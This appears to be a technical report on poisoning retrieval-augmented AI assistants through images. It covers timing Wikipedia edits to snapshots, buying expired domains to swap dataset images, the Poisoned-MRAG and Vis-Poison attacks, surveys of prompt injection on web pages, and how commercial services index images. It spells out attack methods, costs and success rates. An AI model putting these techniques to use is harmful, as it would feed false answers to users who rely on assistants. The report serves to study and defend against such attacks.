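Wikimedia Commons holds more than 150 million media files for Wikipedia and its sister projects. Anyone who registers an account can upload a file, but it doesn't appear in an article until someone edits the article to insert the file's name. Readers then see whichever version of the file Commons currently holds.

An attacker could upload a new picture and edit an article to show it, or replace an existing file with a different picture under the same name. Replacement used to be the more worrying option. It changes every article that shows the file, in every language, and leaves no entry in those articles' histories. In an undated request on Wikimedia's bug tracker, a user listed as wiki.bugzilla complained that image vandalism on Commons was affecting many other projects, and proposed that new users shouldn't be able to replace files until Commons had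 accepted ten of their uploads.

Wikimedia Commons's guideline on overwriting files permits only minor improvements, such as a higher resolution or a corrected spelling on a map. In September 2023, editors found in a discussion that many replacements broke this rule, and they decided to enforce it in software. Now only users with the autopatrol right, which Commons gives to contributors it trusts, can replace files that other people uploaded. A footnote in the guideline still says that any account more than four days old can do so, but this is apparently left over from the earlier rule.

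Other users can ask for an exception for a particular file on the Commons page *Overwriting existing files/Requests*. In May 2024, one user asked for permission just to remove the blank space from an icon. Under Wikimedia Commons's protection policy, only administrators can replace a fully protected file, and they can protect heavily used images indefinitely.

The 2023 restriction doesn't cover a user's own uploads, so a contributor whose picture already appears in an article can still replace it unless an administrator has protected the file. Commons keeps the earlier versions and records who uploaded each one, so anyone who notices the change can trace it.

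Captions are much easier to change than pictures because they are part of the article's text. Edemacu and Shokri misled models by altering only the text that accompanied genuine images. An attacker could try the same on Wikipedia by editing a caption, without uploading anything.

### How editors find bad edits

Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately and relies on people and software to find the bad ones afterwards. Volunteers watch a list of recent changes, and registered users can follow particular articles. Software filters look for wording typical of vandalism. A program called ClueBot NG uses machine learning to identify vandalism and undoes it automatically. A 2013 estimate is that vandalism would stay up twice as long on average without it.

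Administrators can also restrict who edits an article. A semi-protected article can be edited only by accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits, and the next level of protection requires 30 days and 500 edits. These restrictions are mostly on controversial or popular articles. An article about relief valves probably has no such restrictions and few people following it.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how long edits last before someone reverts (undoes) them. They checked every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions from the wording of editors' comments. About half of the reversions came within five minutes and about 90 percent within a day, but roughly 32 percent took more than an hour. The average was 2.5 hours because a minority of edits lasted much longer.

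These figures probably understate how long a careful falsehood would last. They cover only edits that someone reverted, so they omit errors that nobody noticed. They also include crude vandalism that any reader would recognise. In 2005, false and defamatory claims stayed in Wikipedia's biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler from May until September, and for another three weeks on websites that copied Wikipedia. Wikipedia has better defences now, but a wrong date in an obscure article could still go unnoticed for months.

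Carlini and colleagues didn't measure pictures separately. An obscene picture at the top of an article won't last long, but a diagram with one wrong label might outlast most false sentences. Filters that search an edit for suspicious wording can't find a false label inside a picture.

### Timing an edit for a snapshot

A short-lived edit can have a lasting effect if someone copies the article before the edit is reverted. Wikipedia forbids web crawlers from scraping the live site, so people who want the whole encyclopedia download a snapshot, which Wikimedia calls a dump. Carlini and colleagues studied whether an attacker could time edits to get into these snapshots, an attack they call frontrunning poisoning. Their concern was training data, but the same snapshots can supply a retrieval corpus.

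If an attacker changes article $i$ at time $e_i$ and an editor reverts the change at time $r_i$, a snapshot taken at time $s_i$ contains the false version when

$$e_i \le s_i < r_i$$

The attacker therefore needs to know roughly when the snapshot will reach the article. At the time of the study, Wikimedia started a snapshot of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day to complete it. It copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could use the previous snapshot to predict roughly when the next would reach each article. Most of the researchers' predictions were within about 30 minutes of their best estimate of the true time, and that estimate was uncertain by up to about 30 minutes on average.

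Carlini and colleagues then estimated what share of edits would get into a snapshot if an attacker tried once on every article. Because they knew only a range for each snapshot time, from $s_i^{\text{low}}$ to $s_i^{\text{high}}$, they counted an edit as successful only if it was in place before the start of the range and survived until the end:

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{s}_i + a \le s_i^{\text{low}}\big]\,\Big(1 - p_{\text{rev}}\big(\hat{s}_i + a;\; s_i^{\text{high}}\big)\Big)$$

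$D$ is the set of articles, $\hat{s}_i$ is the predicted snapshot time for article $i$, and $a$ shifts all the edits earlier or later. The first factor is 1 if the edit is early enough and 0 if not. $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the probability that an editor reverts the edit before the end of the range. An attacker who edits too late misses the snapshot, but editing earlier gives editors more time to revert the change.

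With the best choice of $a$, the result was 6.5 percent of articles. Carlini and colleagues calculated this from past edits and, for ethical reasons, made no edits themselves. They expect limits on how fast one user can edit and blocks on abusive users to keep a real attacker well below 6.5 percent. But an attacker targeting a single article could try several times.

The figure is an average, but an attacker who wants to influence a particular answer has to edit a particular article. The chance of success could be well above 6.5 percent for the relief valve article, which few people follow, and close to zero for the biography of a president.

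Of the 35 non-English Wikipedias that Carlini and colleagues analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, with estimates ranging from 0.95 to 25.3 percent and a median of 8.2 percent. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing easier to predict.

### Proposed fixes

One of two changes Carlini and colleagues proposed was for Wikimedia to copy articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for the entire snapshot period to be sure of success. They calculated that a random order spread over 24 hours would protect 89.5 percent of articles, given an average review time of 2.5 hours and assuming that the attacker doesn't use more accounts to restore the edit.

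Wikimedia could also delay releasing each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would cut the vandalism left in the snapshot by about 80%. Neither change would help against a false edit that looks correct to reviewers.

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out, but the paper doesn't report that Wikimedia adopted either fix, and it is unclear whether it has since. The maintainers of six image datasets added integrity checks in response to the paper's other attack, in which an attacker buys an expired domain and changes the images at its existing addresses.

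Commons editors have continued to tighten their controls with a new protection level that lets only autopatrolled users and those with higher rights edit a page (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Define new protection level 'autopatrolled' on Commons*). This level and the 2023 restriction both respond to ordinary editing problems, but they also make it harder for a newcomer to plant an image.

### Pictures are not in the text snapshot

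The 6.5 percent estimate applies to articles. Wikipedia's article snapshots contain the text of each article, with the file names and captions of its pictures but not the pictures themselves. Anyone building an image corpus has to download those separately, perhaps weeks later.

This makes the timing attack much weaker for replaced files. If an attacker replaces a diagram on Commons just before the snapshot and an editor restores it an hour later, a company that downloads the pictures the next day gets the genuine diagram. The attacker would have to predict when the company will download the pictures, and companies don't publish their download schedules, unlike Wikimedia with its snapshots.

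An attacker is more likely to succeed with a new file. The edit that adds it to the article only has to last until the snapshot, which records the file's name. The file itself has to stay on Commons until the company downloads it. An editor who removes the picture from the article may not ask Commons to delete it, particularly if it looks like an ordinary photo with a valid licence.

### Snapshots and live pages

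When a user asks a question, some assistants open Wikipedia pages instead of searching a stored copy. A bad edit can affect their answers immediately, but only until someone reverts it or, if the assistant keeps a temporary copy, until that copy expires.

In November 2018, a vandal replaced the main picture in Wikipedia's article on Donald Trump with a picture of a penis, and Apple's assistant Siri briefly showed it in answers about him. The incident shows that a vandal's picture can get from Wikipedia into a widely used assistant before editors remove it. It isn't evidence that a false picture would change what a language model writes, because Siri only displayed the picture and didn't draw conclusions from it.

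A snapshot can prolong an attack. If users ask $\lambda$ questions an hour that draw on an article, an edit that lasts $L$ hours on the live page is expected to affect $\lambda L$ answers. If the system uses a snapshot instead, the expected number is $p\lambda T$, where $p$ is the chance that the snapshot includes the edit and $T$ is how many hours the system uses that snapshot.

At a hypothetical rate of 10 questions an hour, an edit that stays on a live page for the average 2.5 hours affects 25 answers. A system that always uses the newest snapshot keeps each snapshot for about 15 days, or 360 hours, so an edit captured in one would affect 3,600 answers. Because an edit has a 6.5 percent chance of being captured, the expected number of affected answers is 234. Many systems update less often, and an assistant that used a snapshot containing the edit for a year would give the false answer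 throughout that year.

### Poisoned-MRAG

The attacks in *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) start with the planted items already in the collection, so they skip all these obstacles. Each question includes a picture, as in the attack on medical archives. For example, a technician might photograph an old boiler and ask which company built it.

One of the collections contained 481,782 image-text pairs from InfoSeek, a set of questions about pictures that relies on Wikipedia for its answers. With five planted pairs per target question, the attacker's answer appeared up to 98 percent of the time. That was the highest rate across the models and settings tested, so it isn't necessarily typical. If the system retrieves only a few pairs, the five planted ones can fill every place in the results, leaving the model no genuine evidence to compare them with.

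In both variants of the attack, the attacker knows the question and has the picture the user will submit. The dirty-label variant plants pairs that combine this same picture with text supporting the false answer. The attacker doesn't need to know how the retriever works internally, because almost any retriever will match a picture with an exact copy of itself. This variant's weakness is that the text doesn't fit the picture.

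In the clean-label variant, the picture and text fit each other. The attacker starts with a picture that matches the false text, then slightly changes its pixels so that the retriever treats it as similar to the user's picture. This requires access to both the retriever's internals and the user's picture. *DSPrompt* (2026), a paper on defending such systems, notes that most retrieval-stage defences look for a mismatch between image and text, which clean-label pairs are designed to avoid.

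It is a strong assumption that the attacker knows the user's picture. Yang and colleagues, criticizing earlier attacks on medical systems, call it unrealistic to assume that attackers know users' queries in advance. The assumption is more plausible for a widely shared picture that many people might ask about, such as a news photo or a viral meme. An attacker can't have the technician's photo of a boiler before the technician takes it. The attacker could use another photo of the same model, but the match would be less close and the success rate presumably lower.

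*Poisoned-MRAG* also tested duplicate removal and three other defences, and found all four of limited use. The five dirty-label pairs share one picture, so a filter that removes repeated pictures would leave only one pair, but a filter that removes only identical pairs would keep all five if their texts differ. Clean-label pairs can use five different pictures. Even one remaining pair may be enough, since the targeted attack by Ha and colleagues planted only one.

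The paper dates from March 2025, so all the answering models it tested are at least a year and a half old. Newer models may be better at detecting text that doesn't match its image, which would help most against the dirty-label variant. They would have more difficulty detecting a clean-label pair whose false claim is plausible.

### Five pairs and Wikipedia's editors

Dirty-label pairs would be unlikely to last on Wikipedia. *Poisoned-MRAG* acknowledges that manual review like Wikipedia's would expose them. An editor who saw the same photo five times with unrelated text wouldn't need any technical knowledge to remove it.

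Clean-label pairs look more normal, and the pixel changes are too slight for an editor to see. Carlini and colleagues warn that reviewers may miss edits that affect only how a machine interprets the content. But the text still has to contain a false claim, and editors can ask for its source. If nobody checks, the wrong manufacturer might stay in an article about an old boiler.

Five pairs on one subject are harder to place than one. Many collections take only the main picture and opening text from each article, so an attacker would need five articles. Wikipedia normally has one article per subject, so editors would merge or delete the extra ones, and a new account that created them would attract attention. The attacker could instead put the false claim in five existing articles on related subjects, but each extra edit increases the chance that someone finds the whole group. An attacker could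 more easily plant five pairs in a collection that takes every picture in an article or takes files directly from Commons.

One planted pair is therefore a more realistic threat than five. The success rate of up to 98 percent is for five pairs, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who gets only one past the editors.

### What remains after a reversal

Reverting an edit restores the live page, but other copies may remain. What is left depends on what the attacker changed.

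| Change | Who can make it | After editors revert it |
|---|---|---|
| Article text or caption | Almost anyone, unless the article has protection | Any snapshot taken in the meantime keeps the false text |
| New picture in an article | Anyone with an account | A snapshot may keep the file's name, and the file stays on Commons unless an administrator deletes it |
| New version of an existing file | The original uploader, autopatrolled users and users with an exception | New downloads get the restored picture, but earlier downloads keep the false one |

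Wikipedia also keeps old versions of its articles in public histories. These rarely help an attacker, because a retrieval system normally uses only the current version, but they do help a company that has built a collection from a snapshot. The company can wait a day, compare its copy with each article's history and drop any version that editors have since reverted. It can do the same with file histories on Commons. According to Carlini and colleagues' figures, this check would remove about 90 percent of the edits that editors eventually revert, but it can't find a false picture that no editor has noticed.

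## Images on crawled web pages

Anyone can publish a picture on the web, since a domain costs a few dollars a year, some hosts are free, and no maintainer or editor has to approve the page. But an assistant that searches the web for the relief valve's opening pressure reads only a few of the web's billions of pages, so a forged manual page can stay online for years without affecting any answers.

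### From publication to answer

A crawler first has to find the attacker's page. Common Crawl is a non-profit that publishes free copies of a large part of the web. It finds addresses in pages it has already crawled, in sitemaps (lists of a site's pages that the owner publishes) and in feeds, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). It can miss a page that nothing links to, but an attacker can easily get around this by publishing a sitemap or posting a link on a page the crawler already visits.

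The search engine or dataset builder then selects which pictures to keep, and may drop tiny pictures, duplicates and pictures without a description. An edited copy of a well-known photo could be dropped as a duplicate because it looks almost the same as the original.

Ranking eliminates far more pages. Web image search generally ranks a picture by its content, the text around it and the site's reputation. Attackers can write text on their own pages that closely matches a question, but a new site has no reputation. The boiler manufacturer's site, with years of links from installers, will usually rank above it.

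Finally, the assistant has to fetch the picture when someone asks a question. Some systems use a stored copy and others download the picture from the publisher's server. If the assistant reads only the page's text, the picture has no effect.

How long an attack lasts depends on whether the assistant uses a search index or a saved crawl. A search index changes as the search engine revisits pages, while a saved crawl, such as one of Common Crawl's monthly snapshots, stays fixed. Common Crawl mainly saves the code and text of pages, so a company that builds an image corpus from it has to download most pictures separately, using the links.

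An agent that opens a page live gets whatever the server sends at that moment. The site's owner can send an edited picture to AI agents and the genuine one to everyone else, including crawlers. Khodayari and colleagues warn that their survey of the web would miss such pages.

### Links that lead to a different picture

Many large image datasets are lists of links and captions, without the images themselves, because storing and distributing the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Users download the images from the original sites, often years after the list was published.

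Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker can exploit this delay, in an attack called split-view poisoning. When a domain's owner stops paying the regular fee to keep its name, anyone can buy the name. An attacker who buys it controls every picture address on that domain. The dataset's maintainer saw picture $x_i$ at address $i$ when compiling the list, but anyone who downloads the dataset later gets $x_i'$, a picture of the attacker's choice, still paired with the original caption.

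Unlike the edits to Wikipedia snapshots, this attack needs no precise timing, because the attacker keeps the domain for as long as they pay for it. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets used to train image models, for $60 a year. This is roughly 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. The table shows how much an attacker with $1,000 could have bought. Figures in the last two columns are minimums.

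| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older lists generally contain more dead links, but COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so some of its domains had already expired when it was released. To count the downloads an attacker could have poisoned, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800. Their servers returned an error instead of an image, so nobody received false data.

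The study was about training. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, trained a new model on it, and got the model to misclassify a chosen picture in 60 percent of attempts. But a company could also use such a list of image links and captions to build a retrieval corpus. The attacker can't change the captions, but can read them to choose which domains to buy. For example, an attacker could buy the domain of a defunct heating supplier if the captions of its old product photos name the right valve. A system that searches those captions would then find the attacker's picture, even though the attacker wrote no text.

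Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this. They searched CC3M for domains that had new owners and different images, and found one, owned by a speculator who had replaced every image with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they inspected a few thousand of the domains with altered images and found nothing malicious. They could still have missed a small attack, because 183 million images in that dataset no longer closely matched the originals, nearly always for innocent reasons.

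Those innocent changes also complicate the main defence. A maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash $h_i = H(x_i)$ for each picture, a short code that changes completely if even one byte of the file changes. A downloader then keeps a picture only if

$$H(x_i') = h_i$$

Requiring each picture to match its original file exactly stops the attack, but it also removes any picture that its owner has resized or saved again. When Carlini and colleagues checked CC3M in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A strict check would have removed about 62 percent of the pictures still available. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a picture to match one.

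Six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, added cryptographic hashes of this kind as integrity checks in response to the paper. The most popular download program can check them, but only if the user turns the option on. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes when the researchers last checked. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the comparison since 2023, so the current cost of the attack is unknown.

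Buying an expired domain could also help an attacker target a search index, because the domain may keep some of its old reputation and links. The effect would be temporary if the search engine detected the change of ownership, but the attacker would avoid the slow work of building up a new site.

### Instructions found on live pages

In 2026, three groups published surveys of web pages containing instructions for AI systems. All three searched text, so their counts provide almost no information about images. The surveys do show who plants such instructions and why.

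In the most detailed survey, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a website). After removing tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they were left with 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. These pages were on just 285 hosts.

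Further cases from two services that scan internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387. The researchers searched those services specifically for injections, so the extra cases don't affect the estimate of how common injections are. The table gives the purposes of all 15,387 cases, some of which had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
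| Stop AI systems from reusing the site's content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 |

Most of these instructions come from site owners who are annoyed by crawlers or want to protect their content. The promotion category is closest to what someone planting an image would want, but it is narrower than it looks because nearly all of its 542 instructions to cite the page as a source come from a single host.

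Site operators wrote about 81 percent of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. Another 18 percent were in material that other people had supplied, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and 2 percent were in comments. An attacker without a well-known site might prefer to post on someone else's, because an established forum or marketplace already ranks well in searches. Instructions were least common on the 10,000 most popular domains, which are the sites a search is most likely to return.

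The instructions rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models the pages containing 100 of them, in four formats, and asked for a summary each time. When the models received plain text with the page's code removed, they followed the planted instruction in 3.9 percent of trials, and the small models followed it in 8 percent. With the code left in, the rate for all models fell to 1.1 percent. Part of that drop occurred because some pages were too long for some models to process, so it overstates the protection the code provides.

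Google published its own survey in April 2026, also based on Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Google searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches and then had people review them. It found pranks, requests about how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a few malicious instructions to steal data or delete files, most of which looked like experiments.

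Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026 but doesn't give the number of pages. If the category started with 50 pages, the increase would be 16.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, made the stronger claim that attackers are actively using web-based prompt injection. Its report describes 12 cases and 22 techniques. In its data, 28.6 percent of the instructions were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2 percent to destroy data. Khodayari and colleagues classed only about 1 percent of the instructions in their data as attempts to run harmful commands.

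A difference in samples may explain this, because Unit 42 used its own monitoring data rather than a general crawl. Unit 42 doesn't give the number of pages, so readers can't convert its percentages into counts. Attempts to get past AI content moderation make up 9.5 percent of cases in the report's text but 5.5 percent in its chart.

In one of Unit 42's cases, a page advertising supposed military glasses contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. One attempt came close to putting an instruction in an image: a script drew text onto the page as pixels, which a system using OCR might read. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad-review system.

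None of the three surveys reports examining image files. Khodayari and colleagues say that their method misses instructions in images and may therefore underestimate the risk to agents that work from screenshots. They did find instructions in the text descriptions attached to images. Searching the images themselves would require downloading billions of files and running OCR on them. OCR would find only readable instructions, so it would miss a picture that shows something false but contains no words.

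### One edited picture per question

Vis-Poison, the attack that Liang and colleagues published in August 2026, uses such pictures. For each question, the attacker publishes one edited picture somewhere the system might collect it, without writing any text or knowing anything about the victim's models.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a photo of a rooster and a question about how many toes the bird has. A model focuses on the whole bird when it captions the photo, but on the foot when it answers the question. An attacker could therefore change the number of toes without changing the caption much. The system would still index the picture as a rooster and retrieve it for the question about toes, and would focus on the altered foot only when answering.

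For a picture $I$ with caption $c$, and an edited version $I'$ with caption $c'$, the attack needs two things to be true:

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(c'),\, E_t(c)\big) \approx 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{M}(q, I') \sim a'$$

The first condition keeps the edited picture about as easy to retrieve as the original. The second requires the answering model $\mathcal{M}$, given question $q$ and the edited picture, to produce an answer that means the same as the attacker's false answer $a'$. With shared-embedding retrieval, the embeddings of the two pictures must be similar instead.

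The rooster photo is one example of the principle. Liang and colleagues also compared 180 pictures before and after editing. The similarity was above 0.8 for 88 percent of the caption pairs and 99 percent of the image-embedding pairs.

The researchers automated the editing with two open models. Gemma 4-31B planned each change, FLUX.2 edited the picture, and Gemma then checked that the result supported the false answer. Both models ran on a single graphics card, so cost is unlikely to deter attackers. GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer for 74 percent of the edited pictures that passed the check, compared with 60 percent of a sample of unchecked ones. A real attacker could discard failed edits in the same way before publishing.

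The main test used 1,260 edited pictures for questions from WebQA. Half the questions were easy (two models had both answered them correctly without a picture) and half were hard (both models had failed). Liang and colleagues added the edited pictures to collections of everyday photographs, from which the system retrieved one picture per question.

With 30,000 entries in the collection, the end-to-end success rate was between 40.16 and 65.40 percent. The range covers six answering models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-Plus, Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B), two photo collections and both caption-based and shared-embedding retrieval. The model that checked the edits also judged the answers, which might have favoured the attack, but its judgements of the answers agreed closely with those of human reviewers.

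Under the most favourable set-up for each collection and retrieval method, the attack's success rate varied by at most 5 percentage points across the six answering models. Changing the captioning model moved it by 13 to 16 points. The captioning models that described pictures best for retrieval also made the planted pictures easier to find, so a company that improves its captions for users may also help attackers.

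### Which edits work

Some types of false detail misled the models much more often than others. The rates below are averages over the six answering models. These models received the edited picture directly, so the rates don't account for retrieval. Each type has 140 pictures.

| What the edit changes | Example from the dataset | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | A pub's red downspouts become black | 86.9% |
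| An object, replaced by another | Rembrandt holds a sword instead of a book | 83.0% |
| A sign, label or printed number | A street sign shows a different name | 78.6% |
| Surface or pattern | A spiral on a mantis becomes a star | 76.3% |
| A person's appearance or pose | A third medallist has facial hair | 74.0% |
| Shape or size | A bird's tail becomes shorter than its body | 59.2% |
| Scene or lighting | An arch is lit from above instead of below | 58.7% |
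| Number of objects | A coin has an even number of stars | 58.0% |
| Position | A station clock moves to the left | 53.9% |

Changing the number of toes on the rooster would be an edit to an object count, one of the least reliable types of edit. Models are often poor at counting, so they may miss the false number just as they might miss the true one. Changing the pressure on a boiler's label would fall under edits to signs and printed numbers, for which the attacker's answer appeared 79 percent of the time.

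The models were also easier to mislead on questions they couldn't answer on their own. They gave the attacker's answer to 76 percent of the hard questions and 63 percent of the easy ones. Most models have probably never learned the opening pressure of a particular valve, so the technician's question would presumably be a hard one.

Automatic checks caught few of the pictures. A program designed to detect doctored photos blocked 4 percent of a sample of 180. Another system, which checked the captions for injected instructions and false claims, blocked 23 percent. It could find nothing false in a caption that left out the altered detail.

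Giving the model three pictures instead of one helped a little. Across 180 cases, the share of answers that followed the edited picture fell from 70.6 to 63.1 percent, with reductions of 3 to 11 points for individual models. The edited picture had ranked first in all of these cases, so the test measures only the benefit of the two extra pictures. A system that retrieves three pictures would also pass on edited ones that rank second or third. Liang and colleagues don't report how often that happens, so retrieving three pictures could reduce the attack's success by less than it did in this test, or even increase it.

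### What the web adds

Liang and colleagues inserted the pictures in these tests directly into the test collections, so the pictures never had to rank on the web. There, an edited picture would usually also compete with its original. Liang and colleagues suggest encyclopedia pages and image search results as sources of pictures to edit. An original from a search result already ranks well, and it usually stays online after the attacker copies it. A search for a famous Rembrandt painting would probably return museum and encyclopedia pages long before an edited copy on an unknown site. Liang and colleagues don't say whether their collections included the unedited originals.

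Web attackers control the text as well as the image, an advantage that Vis-Poison gives up. On their own page, they can name the file, write the description and put the expected question in the heading. This should help most with subjects that few other pages cover. The valve on a discontinued boiler is a better target than the painting, because the manufacturer may have taken its own manual offline.

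Because publishing pictures costs little, an attacker could partly make up for poor ranking by publishing many of them. Suppose that a web search returned each edited picture for 1 percent of the questions it was made for, a figure invented for illustration. The models gave the attacker's answer for about 70 percent of the pictures they received, so the attack would succeed about 0.7 percent of the time. Someone who published 1,000 pictures, each for a different question, could then expect about seven successes if each question was asked once. That might be enough for someone who wants to spread errors about a range of products, but not for someone who needs a particular technician to get a particular wrong answer. A search engine might also treat a new site with 1,000 doctored pictures as spam.

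On their own site, attackers control every pixel they publish, although a search engine may shrink the copy it stores. They also decide when the image changes, and nobody else can revert it, whereas on Wikipedia an editor can. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages where they had found instructions. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66 percent already contained the instructions.

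Someone who discovers a false picture can complain to the hosting company or the search engine, but the domain's public record often hides the owner's name. An attacker can also put the genuine picture back after the assistant has used the false one, so the page's address may not be enough to investigate a wrong answer. A company that wants to investigate has to save each picture its assistant fetches.

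## How deployed products process images before indexing

Suppose someone saves a forged boiler page as a PNG file in the heating company's manuals folder. If the company built its assistant with OpenAI's file search, the system would reject the file. Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service for developers, would skip it unless a developer had turned on image extraction. Google's File Search could index it as an image and keep a copy. Putting the same page inside a PDF could change the result.

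### Microsoft 365 Copilot and SharePoint

Copilot finds a company's files partly through Microsoft's semantic index, which compares embeddings. Microsoft says the company-wide part of this index comes from "text-based" files in SharePoint, where many companies keep shared documents. In May 2026, the supported types included Word, PowerPoint, PDF and OneNote files but no image formats, so a standalone photo shouldn't get into the index. Word, PowerPoint and PDF files can be as large as 512 MB, so they can hold many pictures. Microsoft indexes new SharePoint documents daily but updates the index immediately when an indexed document changes, so a forged page inserted into an existing manual could affect answers sooner than a new file would.

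The index also covers each user's own mailbox, but not shared mailboxes. A forged message to the shared address for orders would therefore reach fewer users through this index than through an assistant that searches shared mail. Microsoft doesn't say whether it indexes pictures in emails.

Images inside documents are more likely to be processed. In September 2025, Microsoft announced that Copilot Chat could analyse images in a PDF, Word or PowerPoint file, but only if the user uploaded the file or named it in the prompt. A later roadmap entry, Microsoft's *Now smarter with visuals* (2026), does not mention this condition. It describes Copilot Chat basing its answers on charts, diagrams and screenshots inside these files, and Microsoft had marked the feature as launched by late August 2026. Microsoft had already launched the same feature for declarative agents, which are versions of Copilot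 with their own instructions and files, according to its *Now smarter with visuals* (2025).

Neither entry explains whether Copilot searches the pictures themselves or looks at them only after the document's text has matched the question. If the text has to match, the attacker must surround the picture with relevant words, which is easy for anyone who can save a document. Microsoft's *Retrieve grounding data* says that the API for using Copilot's retrieval from other software returns text extracts. Those extracts could include captions or words that OCR has read from pictures, so they don't show whether Copilot searches pictures either.

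Scanned PDFs are a separate case because each page is a picture and may contain no text. In January 2026, Microsoft announced in *Newly created Declarative Agents now understand referenced scanned PDFs* that it would support scans in SharePoint, which it said had been hard for agents to use. The feature was still in development in May. Until it is released, an agent built on the heating company's scanned manuals may have trouble reading both the genuine pages and any forged ones.

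SharePoint's OCR feature originally worked on PDFs and image files, and Microsoft has since extended it to pictures inside Word, PowerPoint and Excel files (Microsoft, 2025). OCR could make the words in a standalone image searchable even though Microsoft doesn't list image formats among those the semantic index supports. It is unclear whether Copilot uses those words, since Microsoft's description of the index doesn't mention OCR.

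Microsoft's instructions for building agents are ambiguous too. A menu option for adding knowledge to an agent is called "Upload images and files", but the table of accepted file types lists no image formats.

Employees may now also see a planted picture themselves. Collab365's *Microsoft Copilot now shows images from your files and meetings* (2026) reports that in July Copilot began displaying charts and slides in its answers. A forged chart might make a false answer more convincing, but the employee could also notice the forgery without opening the file.

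### Azure AI Search

Azure AI Search ignores images by default. A developer can have it extract the pictures from documents or turn each PDF page into one picture, according to Microsoft's *Document Extraction cognitive skill* in the Chinese edition of the Azure documentation. Microsoft charges extra for image extraction, so some companies probably leave it off to save money rather than for security.

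With extraction on, the service first normalises every image, shrinking large ones to a maximum width and height and turning sideways ones upright. Customers can't opt out, but they can set the maximum width anywhere from 50 to 10,000 pixels. In an example Microsoft published in 2024, a 5,000 by 3,000 pixel picture becomes a 500 by 300 pixel JPEG.

The developer then decides what to do with the normalised image. According to Microsoft, OCR produces plain text and the position of each piece of text on the image. A chat model can write a caption, or an embedding model can index the picture directly, as in Microsoft's *Vectorize images and text*. The developer can combine these options. The set-up in Microsoft's *Extract, chunk, and embed multimodal content with the Document Layout skill* also stores cropped copies of the pictures for the developer's application to retrieve later.

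For new projects, that tutorial recommends Azure Content Understanding, a newer component that writes descriptions of images. If developers follow the advice, caption-based retrieval will become more common among Azure customers. Microsoft warns that the component may give different results for Word and PDF files because it handles their images differently. A company that has tested its defences with a picture in a PDF can't assume it would get the same result with that picture in a Word file.

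### Google, Amazon and OpenAI

File Search is Google's retrieval tool for developers who use the Gemini models. It embeds only text unless the developer chooses the model gemini-embedding-2 when creating a store, according to Google's documentation of September 2026. A store with that model accepts PNG and JPEG images of up to 4K by 4K pixels, and any file can be up to 100 MB. Solovyev and Dwivedi write in *Gemini API File Search is now multimodal* that the tool works with "native image data", so it doesn't have to turn pictures into words first.

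Google deletes the uploaded file after 48 hours, but the indexed data stays in the File Search store until someone deletes it. Removing the forged boiler page from the manuals folder therefore wouldn't remove it from the store. The stored data also helps an investigation, because when an answer cites an image, the developer can download the exact piece that the model referred to.

File Search accepts PDFs and office files, but Google doesn't say whether it embeds the pictures inside them. File Search's rules also may not apply to Gemini Enterprise, which searches Drive directly. It is unclear how Gemini Enterprise treats pictures in Drive files, and therefore whether an attack like GeminiJack could work with the instructions in a picture.

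In November 2025, AWS's *Multimodal retrieval for Bedrock Knowledge Bases now generally available* announced image search for Amazon's managed retrieval service. Customers can search with a picture, as in the attack on medical archives. Classmethod's *Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases multimodal search is now generally available* describes the two main ways to process images. Bedrock Data Automation converts them to text before indexing, while Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings indexes them directly. Customers can also have a general-purpose model read the documents, and can change the prompt it uses.

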